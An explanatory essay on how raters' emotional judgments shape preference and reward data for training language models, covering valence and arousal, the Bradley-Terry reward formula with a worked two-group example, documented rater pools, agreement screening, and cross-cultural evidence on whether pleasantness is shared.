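# Whose Feelings Define Valence in Preference and Reward Data

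## How an emotional judgment becomes a reward

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them to predict text and then adjust their behavior using human judgments. Some of these judgments are explicitly about emotion, as when a person marks a sentence as sad, angry or joyful. Others pick the better of two chatbot replies. Both kinds bring a person's sense of what is pleasant, kind or offensive into the data. The people who give the judgments are called raters, and all the raters behind one dataset make up its rater pool. Raters differ from one another, but the usual training method fits a single score to all their judgments. Whose sense of pleasant and unpleasant that score reflects depends on who the raters were, what question they answered, and how their disagreements are combined.

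### Valence and arousal

Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling its valence. Joy has positive valence, while fear and anger have negative valence. Arousal is how calm or excited a person feels, and it varies separately from valence. Contentment and elation are both pleasant, but elation has higher arousal. Boredom and panic differ in the same way, though both are unpleasant.

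The best-known model of these two properties comes from Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*. Russell argued that two scales were enough to describe feelings, while most other psychologists at the time used six to twelve independent ones, such as sadness, anxiety and elation. His model arranges feelings in a circle around the crossing point of two axes, a horizontal one from displeasure to pleasure and a vertical one from sleepiness to arousal. Pleasure is at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90 and distress at 135, followed by misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment.

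To test the order, Russell asked 36 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to arrange those eight concepts in a circle, with similar feelings close together and opposite feelings across from each other. Ten of them produced exactly the order he had predicted, and the median correlation between a student's arrangement and the prediction was 0.80. The students also sorted 28 emotion words into the eight categories. "Happy" came out at about 8 degrees on the circle, which is almost pure pleasure, and "excited" at about 49. Students disagreed about where some words belonged. Seventeen put "astonished" under excitement and eighteen under arousal.

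*Ousiometrics* compared Russell's placements of emotion words with word ratings from the late 2010s and found general agreement, except in the region of aggressive feelings. But Russell's sorting tasks drew on what students knew about emotion words, not on what they felt at that moment (he analyzed reports of current mood separately, from 343 people). People who agree about emotion words can also disagree a lot about texts. For example, two people might put "annoyed" in the same place in the circle but disagree about whether a given email is annoying.

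### What a rater is asked

*EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) uses the example of the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist who wrote it may have felt nothing in particular, while an Italian reader and a French reader will probably feel opposite things. The questions "what does the writer feel?" and "what do I feel?" can therefore have different correct answers for the same headline, and neither answer determines whether the headline is good.

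Buechel and Hahn built a dataset around this difference. They collected ratings of valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) for about 10,000 English sentences, with five raters per sentence for the writer's feeling and five for the reader's. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotional responses to literature, still separates the emotion a text expresses from the emotion it evokes.

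For the reader's question, Buechel and Hahn asked raters to imagine how people would react on average, and to ignore their own opinions and experiences as well as they could. Each answer is therefore a rater's guess about how the average reader would react, and the raters were workers in the UK, the US, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. For the writer's question, the instructions offered hints, for example that sentences in the past tense or the third person tend to express rather neutral feelings. Buechel and Hahn made both choices to have firmer grounds for excluding untrustworthy workers. They caught these workers with test sentences, for which three linguistics students had helped to set the acceptable answers. This is a sensible precaution against cheating, but it also narrows the range of reactions that can get into the data.

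Raters agreed fairly well on valence and less well on arousal. A rater's valence scores correlated with the averaged scores at 0.70 for the writer's feeling and 0.74 for the reader's. For arousal, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.60. These figures slightly overstate agreement because each rater's own score is part of the average.

An emotion label records which feeling a text expresses, or how strongly, whereas a preference label records which of two replies to the same request a rater judged better. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, explains that developers use preferences for questions with no correct answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Instructions to raters seldom mention feelings. OpenAI's published guidance for the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes pages on ranking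 replies as helpful, truthful and harmless, but raters largely had to work out for themselves whether a curt but accurate reply counts as less "helpful" than a gentle one.

The form of the question also matters. Anthropic's early interface for Claude gave raters an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one reply. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote, allows ties. Lambert reports that almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected", so a reply that a rater found slightly nicer is recorded the same way as one that a rater found far less offensive.

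### How much tone affects preference labels

Raters' choices vary with emotional tone even when nobody mentions emotion to them. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to sort Chatbot Arena replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and compared their win rates in user votes. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Negative replies, meaning slightly dismissive or mildly critical ones, lost to every other tone. But very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

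Those raw win rates are weaker evidence for an effect of tone than they appear, because cheerful replies may also be longer or better. When Chen and colleagues fitted tone together with length and formatting, a very positive tone still raised a reply's chance of winning and a neutral tone still lowered it, but the coefficient for length was about eight times the one for a very positive tone. They note that the analysis is observational.

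Other datasets give weaker or even contrary results. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between whether a reply was chosen and its sentiment (0.017) or politeness markers (-0.007). *HumT DumT* (2025) found that, across several preference datasets, preferred replies were about 4% less human-like in tone than rejected ones. For greetings, however, preferred replies were 3% more human-like. Human-like is not the same as warm, but this reversal suggests that an overall correlation can be near zero because a tone that helps in one kind of conversation can hurt in another.

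The rater pool may also matter. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the traits associated with chosen responses in different datasets. Raters in PRISM, who were deliberately drawn from diverse backgrounds, favored politer and less casual language than visitors to Chatbot Arena did. PRISM's conversations also centered on controversial topics, so the difference could come from the subject matter rather than the raters. On this evidence, tone has a modest effect on preference labels, its direction depends on the request and perhaps on the rater, and there is no general bonus for warmth.

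### From comparison to trained model

The standard method for turning preference labels into behavior is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to score well on the reward model.

In the first step, developers choose who rates, what to ask the raters for, how to check their answers and how to combine them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that existing pipelines differ widely in these choices, often without a stated reason.

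In the second step developers train a reward model, which assigns each reply a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For replies A and B to the same request:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The formula also works backwards. If a fraction p of raters prefers A, the gap that fits is the logarithm of the odds:

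r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

During training, each label adds a loss of ln(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen reply's reward minus the rejected reply's. The loss is small when the chosen reply has the higher reward and large when it has the lower one. If two replies have many labels and nothing else constrains their rewards, the total loss is smallest when the difference between their rewards equals the log-odds of one being chosen over the other.

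The usual reading of this formula, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, is that developers draw a rater at random, each reply has one underlying utility, and choices vary because raters have biases that follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Under that reading, the choices of a person who dislikes effusive replies are noisy measurements of a utility that is the same for everyone. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the same point from voting theory in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They argue that the method treats raters as interchangeable, and that where raters truly disagree, fitting a reward amounts to counting votes.

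In the third step the language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward higher scores. Left alone, this process can carry the model far from where it started, so developers subtract a penalty. They maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution to this problem has a simple form. For two replies,

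new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

and since exp(r(A) − r(B)) is just p / (1 − p), Slocum and colleagues can state the result directly in terms of the raters: training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The same result holds for direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a user writes that they have failed an exam, and there are two equally accurate replies. The warm reply opens with sympathy and encouragement, while the cool reply goes straight to the rules for retaking the exam.

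The rater pool contains two groups. Seventy percent of raters belong to a group whose members prefer the warm reply with probability 0.8. The other 30% belong to a group whose members prefer it with probability 0.3; perhaps they find sympathy from a machine presumptuous. If labels come from raters in proportion to their numbers, the share of labels in favor of the warm reply is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.09 = 0.65

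The reward gap that fits these labels is ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. Separate reward models for the two groups would have gaps of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85. The pooled gap is too small for the larger group and has the wrong sign for the smaller one.

If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.2, the trained model's odds of giving the warm reply are exp(0.62 / 0.2), or about 22 to 1. It therefore gives that reply about 96% of the time.

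| Labels come from | Probability of preferring the warm reply | Reward gap | Warm replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger group only | 0.80 | 1.39 | 99.9% |
| The smaller group only | 0.30 | −0.85 | 1.4% |
| The whole pool | 0.65 | 0.62 | 96% |

With β at 0.2, users see the cool reply about 4% of the time, although 35% of the labels favored it. This is a mild case, because Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, the warm reply would appear 99.8% of the time. The starting model can weaken this effect. If it gave the warm reply only one time in five, training with β at 0.2 would raise that to about 85%.

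The mix of raters has a large effect, even when the raters' feelings stay the same. With equal numbers from each group, the pooled probability falls to 0.55 and the warm reply appears 73% of the time. With the original group sizes swapped, the warm reply appears 27% of the time.

How developers combine ratings also matters. Suppose three raters judge each pair and developers keep only the majority verdict, which Halpern and colleagues say is common. Then 72% of the final labels favor the warm reply, and the trained model gives that reply 99% of the time.

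In real training, a reward model has to generalize from one request to others, optimization rarely reaches the exact solution, and there are usually more than two candidate replies. Halpern and colleagues describe an idealized result for more than two replies, in which the reward ranks each reply by its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This is the voting rule known as the Borda count. It tends to favor replies that few raters strongly object to over replies that divide them, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. For tone, that could well mean favoring mild pleasantness, though the theorem is only about rankings.

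Whether 96% is a bad outcome depends on why 35% of the votes went to the cool reply. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in a widely used dataset from Anthropic, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If the votes for the cool reply came from inattention, raising 65% to 96% removes mistakes, much as a majority vote would. If they came from people who reliably dislike effusive sympathy, it removes those people's preference. This second kind of disagreement is systematic. It leans the same way whenever the same kind of rater or condition recurs, so collecting more ratings does not remove it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) argue in *SharedRep-RLHF* that a single score then favors the dominant groups, which is why some methods keep the groups separate.

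### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa compares two sets of labels and discounts the agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two raters who agree on 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6. When one answer is much more common than the other, chance agreement is high and kappa can be very low even if the raters usually agree. In a check by Findeis and colleagues, two sets of labels matched 78% of the time on whether politeness was relevant to a comparison, yet kappa was only 0.09. Basic kappa is suited to categories, not continuous scores, so Buechel and Hahn reported correlations instead. Alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings,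 and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. For both statistics, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Neither statistic identifies which raters disagree with each other. In the exam example, two raters drawn at random would agree 54.5% of the time, but so would two raters from a pool with no groups, where everyone preferred the warm reply with probability 0.65.

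### Four views and three questions

Researchers explain disagreement in emotional ratings in different ways, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. One view is that valence is largely shared, so most disagreement is noise and a reasonably careful pool of raters is enough. A second is that ratings reflect the rater's culture and identity, so changing the pool changes what counts as kind or offensive. A third is that ratings reflect the conditions of the work, including how consistently people answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) links this consistency to how harmful people judge content to be. A fourth is that only the person who has the feeling can label it, so any outside reader's label is a guess, even when many readers agree.

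These views can all be partly right, and they disagree largely over empirical questions. How closely does disagreement between raters follow demographic lines such as age, gender, race and country? Do reward models reflect the emotional judgments of the particular people who rated, or does the difference disappear in training? Does using a different pool of raters, or combining their ratings differently, change how the trained model behaves?

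## Who supplies the ratings

Answering these questions requires detailed information about raters, which developers seldom publish. Five datasets are well documented. Four of them appeared between 2020 and 2024 and are now out of date because rating work has changed a great deal, but outsiders still know more about their rater pools than about any current one.

### Emotion labels from readers in India

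*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of 58,009 English Reddit comments, with labels for 27 emotions, such as gratitude, annoyance and grief, plus a neutral label. Its 82 raters were all native English speakers from India. Three raters labeled each comment, and if they had no label in common, two more raters labeled it.

The raters had to identify the emotions that the writer was expressing, using a short definition and a few examples of each emotion. They could choose several, but only ones they felt reasonably confident about, and they had to choose "neutral" if they were not sure of any. They did not see who had written a comment or which Reddit forum it came from, so they had little context for telling teasing from hostility, particularly when the writer lived in another country.

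Before any rater saw the data, the research team also removed comments with offensive or adult words. They checked comments about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability by hand and deleted the ones they judged offensive. They kept mildly vulgar comments because they considered these central to learning about negative emotions. So which unpleasant comments the raters saw depended partly on what the researchers found too offensive to include.

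In GoEmotions, at least two raters chose the same label for 94% of the comments, but at least three did for only 31%. When training their own emotion classifier, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen. But they published all the individual ratings, including those for about 4,000 comments on which no two raters agreed, so the dataset is useful for studying disagreement.

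Demszky and colleagues defend their choice of raters by citing an earlier finding that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion largely along the same dimensions, but that study tested tone of voice, not text. Two groups can also share the same dimensions and still give different answers. For example, both may distinguish annoyance from anger but disagree about where one becomes the other. Demszky and colleagues leave cross-cultural robustness to future work and warn users of the dataset that the raters' common background probably affects the labels.

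### The small pools behind early chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their preference raters in 2022. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree. In an earlier OpenAI survey of 21 raters, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), respondents were more likely to be White and American than those in 2022.

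For each request, an InstructGPT contractor ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, all from the same person. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The rankings used for training covered about 33,000 requests, or more than 800 per contractor on average. One contractor's taste in tone could therefore affect a noticeable part of the data, and its influence would be hard to detect where nobody else had judged the same replies.

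Ouyang and colleagues say the model was learning from the raters and also from the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

Anthropic used an even smaller pool of raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues began with US workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced some 80% of the early data. The researchers then settled on about 30 regular workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The 15 or so from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80% to 85% of this group's comparisons in a given week. A second, larger group mainly tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two.

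The researchers also tried Mechanical Turk workers from other countries but found their work considerably worse. They based this on spot checks rather than a systematic study, and this informal impression strongly influenced the nationality of the pool.

Anthropic's raters typed their own requests and judged the replies they received, so they were closer to users than OpenAI's raters, who mostly judged replies to other people's requests. Bai and colleagues largely let Anthropic's raters decide what "helpful" meant, but the longer instructions included advice about emotion. If someone describes a difficult personal situation, helping "might involve showing empathy and understanding", whereas someone with a practical question just wants a concise answer. The assistant was always supposed to be polite and friendly. A rater who disliked sympathy from a machine would have had to set that feeling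 aside or go against the guidance. The researchers also left out comparisons where a rater marked only the weakest preference.

### One broad pool and one very narrow one

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to broaden the range of people supplying ratings in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. They matched 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries with quotas for each world region.

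Each participant was asked to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

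A code links every rating in PRISM to a detailed profile of the participant who gave it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data lack such links because both companies kept their demographic surveys anonymous. But PRISM's participants all speak English, 40% of them come from two countries, and the sample as a whole leans White, Western and educated. Participants rated only the replies in their own conversations, so two groups that give different scores may have asked about different things. The researchers also told the models to answer in at most 50 words, which leaves little room for a sympathetic opening. *PRISM-X* (2026) draws on PRISM to study fine-tuning for individual users.

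*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has the narrowest and most recent pool of raters. It introduces a benchmark of 3,725 response pairs for testing reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science, who also co-wrote the paper, labeled the pairs. They wrote a criterion for each comparison, and then all three judged which response met it better. The team discarded 15% of the original items because the three disagreed.

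Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria leave less room for cultural or individual interpretation, so the lack of demographic variety matters less. This is persuasive for a criterion such as whether a reply discourages illegal acts, but less so for another of their examples, whether a poem describes two cats vividly. Removing the disagreements also removes the items most likely to show that people's reactions differ. A high score on this benchmark therefore shows that a reward model agrees with three people, but only on items where they agreed with each other.

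| Source | Raters | Location | Selection | Judges per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demszky and colleagues | 82 | India | Native English speakers | 3 or 5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | Mostly US and Southeast Asia | Agreement with researchers, writing, self-assessment | Usually 1 |
| Bai and colleagues | About 30 regulars, plus a larger group | Mostly US | Quality of writing | 1, the person chatting |
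| Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 | UK, US and many other countries | Demographic and regional quotas | 1, the person chatting |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 | China, by affiliation | Authors of the paper | 3 |

### What screening for agreement selects

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters with four tests. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked replies by quality, wrote replies to sensitive requests, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. For the first two tests, the researchers compared candidates' answers with their own labels, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. "Sensitive" meant anything that could "elicit strong negative feelings", including judgmental or political text. So the first test was partly about valence, and OpenAI judged candidates by its researchers' sense of what upsets people.

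Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and they added the fourth test because they could not legally hire by demographic criteria. But an agreement test can't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one with different reactions, because both lose points.

The exam example from the previous section shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the researchers share the taste of the larger group, the 70% of raters who usually prefer the warm reply. They test every candidate on 20 pairs, some about accuracy and some about tone, and require at least 15 matching answers. Candidates from the larger group match the researchers on each pair with probability 0.8. Candidates from the smaller group are just as good on accuracy but differ on tone, so they match with probability 0.6. The chance of passing is 80% for the larger group and 13%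 for the smaller group, so the smaller group falls from 30% of candidates to about 6% of raters.

Among raters who pass the screening, the average probability of preferring the warm reply is 0.77, compared with 0.65 without screening. With the same training settings (β = 0.2), users would see the cool reply about once in 400 times instead of about once in 23. This happens even though nobody in the example intended to exclude anyone and every rater who passed answered honestly.

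OpenAI's evidence suggests that the effect in practice was smaller, at least for overall quality. The researchers hired a second group of raters from the same two vendors without a screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The researchers also divided the screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

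These results are good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of 40 individuals, but weaker evidence about tone. Raters who disagree about sympathy can still agree that InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3. The unscreened group also came from the same vendors, so it may not have differed much in background.

Anthropic instead selected raters for the quality and variety of their writing. Its researchers later judged about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters on only 63% of them. This is probably the source of the 37% disagreement that Slocum and colleagues mention. If so, that figure measures disagreement between raters and researchers, not among raters. Bai and colleagues also noticed that workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, since choosing between two replies is harder on those topics. Screening on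 those scores would have removed some of the people who brought up the hardest subjects, which presumably include emotional ones.

OpenAI was not the only group to select raters by agreement. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a standard way to get good feedback is to keep only raters who agree closely with experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers promoting the best performers, such as those with high agreement, to "super raters".

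### Who rates now

In 2025 and 2026, much of the work moved from general crowdworkers to professionals on contract. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models. Mercor, one of the largest, told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 2026). Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it is now seeking Chinese developers too (The Information, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Competing models may therefore learn from overlapping groups of people.

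"Expert" describes these workers' training better than their current circumstances. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find work. A law degree is a good reason to trust someone's judgment about a contract, but not obviously about how to comfort a stranger.

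凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. After an AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé, Mercor put her on a project where several hundred people wrote sample requests, ideal answers, and detailed checklists of what made an answer ideal. When that project ended abruptly, she took another, assessing real users' conversations with a chatbot, including whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing English. Marketing experience helps someone judge prose, but probably not whether a correction feels kind or humiliating to a Malaysian or Vietnamese learner.

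Raters comparing pairs of replies each apply their own taste, but whoever writes a checklist decides what tone is suitable for everyone who uses it. Other people or models can then apply that decision to many replies.

Users also supply ratings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for example, choose to take part and vote on answers to their own requests. Their votes record more directly what pleased the person asking, but only for the kind of person who visits such a site.

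AI models supply a growing share of the judgments. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) traces the shift from large human datasets to model-generated data. Typically, developers give a model a list of objectives, have it produce responses that follow them, and train on the contrast between those and unfiltered responses. The Omni-Reward training set includes 69,000 pairs for which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the preference and the label, while three other models checked that the two were consistent. Human taste still enters such data through the objectives and whatever ratings shaped the judging model, but it is much harder to trace to particular people.

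### What developers do not disclose

Chalkidis used ten questions to assess the public documentation of six model series from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering models up to August 2025. The documents mostly disclose the form of the task, such as whether raters compared replies or edited them, but contain little about how the companies selected and trained raters, or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also found that recent documents disclose less about the collection of human feedback than early ones. The 2022 papers on InstructGPT and on Anthropic's assistant, which include surveys and screening rules, are therefore still unusually informative, although they describe a few dozen people who rated models that are long out of date.

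The companies have commercial reasons for this, since a good dataset gives them an advantage over competitors. But the raters often know little themselves. On Katya's first project, the managers called the company whose model she was training only "the client", and nobody told her what the data were for.

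## The case that pleasant and unpleasant are much the same for everyone

If people everywhere find the same things pleasant and unpleasant, it matters little that developers don't disclose who their raters are. Forty contractors, 82 readers in India or three doctoral students would produce roughly the same labels, apart from mistakes. This view has considerable support from a simple statistical argument and from evidence in linguistics and psychology that people agree more about valence than about arousal.

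### What averaging can remove

Suppose that each text has one true degree of pleasantness, v, and that each rater's score is this value plus a personal error:

score = v + error

The error covers misreadings, passing moods and hasty clicks. If its typical size (its standard deviation) is σ, then the average of n raters' scores has a typical error of

σ / √n

On a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a single rater is typically off by 1.5 points, the average of four raters by 0.75, of 25 raters by 0.3, and of 100 raters by 0.15. Halving the error takes four times as many raters, but adding enough raters can make it as small as needed.

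The same arithmetic applies to very noisy data. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, filmed people's faces as they watched short videos. One American's facial reaction captured only 14.5% of the variance in the average American reaction. By their formula, which assumes the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to the number of people, five reactions would capture 46%, twenty 77% and a hundred 94%.

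The argument assumes that v is the same for every rater, that raters' errors on a given text average out to zero, and that those errors are independent. If tiredness or a badly worded instruction pushes many raters in the same direction, their errors are correlated and do not cancel.

When v differs between groups, as taste did in the exam example, the average depends on the mix of raters. Adding more raters makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this dependence.

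Small differences between groups do much less harm. If a pool leans by b points on a text, the typical error of its average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

With a lean of 0.3 and σ = 1.5, five raters give an error of 0.73, almost all of it from noise. Without the lean, the error would be 0.67. The lean matters as much as the noise only at about 25 raters per text. Most emotion datasets have far fewer, so if the groups really do differ by only a few tenths of a point, their developers would gain more from hiring additional raters than from hiring different ones. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, but a reward model fits patterns across thousands of comparisons, which also averages out some of the noise.

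### What shared words reveal

The broadest evidence comes from dictionaries. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues compared emotion words in 2,474 spoken languages using colexification, which is when a language has one word for two concepts. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of English "funny", which means both humorous and odd. Speakers tend to use one word for two things that seem alike to them. Persian has a word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for both grief and anxiety. Grief may therefore be closer to regret for Persian speakers and closer to anxiety for Dargwa speakers.

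Jackson and colleagues drew a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families. Two concepts were linked if some language in the family used the same word for both, and the link was stronger if more languages did. An algorithm then divided each network into clusters of closely linked emotions.

The clusters differed widely between language families. On an index where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more similarity than chance, pairs of families averaged 0.09, compared with 0.35 for color words. Neighboring families had more similar clusters than distant ones, as one would expect if people borrow and inherit emotion concepts. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Meaning of Emotion* (2019) gives the example of "surprise", which is close to "fear" in Austronesian languages but close to "hope" and "want" in Tai-Kadai languages.

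Yet valence and activation (arousal) were the best predictors of the clusters across language families. The researchers asked 200 people online to score the concepts on six properties: valence, activation, dominance, certainty, sociality, and whether the emotion makes people approach or avoid things. They used the scores to predict which cluster each concept belonged to, then left out one property at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. Of the 19 families where they could do this, leaving out valence worsened the prediction most in 13, and leaving out activation worsened it most in six. The other four properties mattered far less. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom fell into the same cluster, although some Austronesian languages have one word for "pity" and "love".

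This is impressive support for a shared valence, because scores from 200 people helped to predict the vocabulary of languages that hardly any of them could have spoken. But the analysis used the same scores for every language, so it had no separate score to show whether speakers of Tai-Kadai languages, for example, find surprise more pleasant than other people do.

Colexification is also an imperfect sign of similarity. The English word "bear" can mean an animal or to endure, and ancient Greek used one word for medicine and poison. To test how much this matters, Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021), in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*, dropped patterns found in only a few languages, estimated each word's valence from the words linked to it, and compared the estimates with people's ratings. Linked words tended to have similar ratings, though English speakers gave all the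 ratings, and only for English words.

Park, Kikutani and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a much smaller sorting experiment, reported in *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean*. They asked Japanese and Korean participants to group 30 emotion words by meaning, and valence was the most prominent dimension for both groups. Beyond valence, the Japanese participants gave more weight to whether a feeling is socially engaging than to arousal, while the Korean participants were sensitive to arousal.

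### Ratings of single words

Psychologists have also asked people how pleasant words are, and they publish the average ratings as "norms" for use in experiments. *Valence and Arousal Ratings for 420 Finnish Nouns by Age and Gender* (Söderholm, Häyry and colleagues, 2013) reports ratings from 996 Finnish speakers aged 16 to 77. Each person rated a quarter of the nouns from 1 (very unpleasant) to 7 (very pleasant).

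Age and gender had statistically significant but tiny effects on valence ratings. Whether a noun was in the positive, neutral or negative group accounted for 68% of the variance, after setting aside variance due to the other factors. Age and gender each accounted for 0.1%. The largest effect involving the raters' background, at 1.5%, was that age groups differed in how strongly they reacted to positive and negative nouns. Women rated negative nouns 2.10 on average, and men rated them 2.30. For positive nouns, the averages were 5.66 and 5.38.

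The 68% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose nouns that were likely to be clearly pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, then grouped them by the ratings they received. The gaps between men and women do not depend on that grouping in the same way, and at 0.2 to 0.3 points they are small enough that noise in a small pool of raters would hide them. A few gaps were larger. For example, teenage boys rated negative nouns at 2.65 and teenage girls rated them at 2.09, although only 23 boys took part.

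Söderholm and colleagues also compared their average ratings for Finnish nouns with norms for the same words in other languages. Valence correlated at 0.93 with the English norms and 0.94 with the Spanish ones, while arousal correlated at only 0.67 and 0.60. The lower figures may be due to people finding it hard to judge how exciting a word is, rather than to culture, since an earlier set of ratings for Finnish nouns agreed with the new one almost perfectly on valence but hardly at all on arousal.

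In the most recent comparison of this kind, *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) compared English, Polish and French using word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. For each language, they looked for the direction in this space along which people's ratings rise from unpleasant to pleasant. The three spaces had been aligned using translation pairs, so they could measure how closely the directions matched, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

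| Comparison | Measure | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and English norms, 156 nouns | Correlation | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Finnish and Spanish norms, 156 nouns | Correlation | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Two sets of Finnish ratings, 54 nouns | Correlation | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| English and Polish | Match of directions | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 |
| English and French | Match of directions | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
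| Polish and French | Match of directions | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 |

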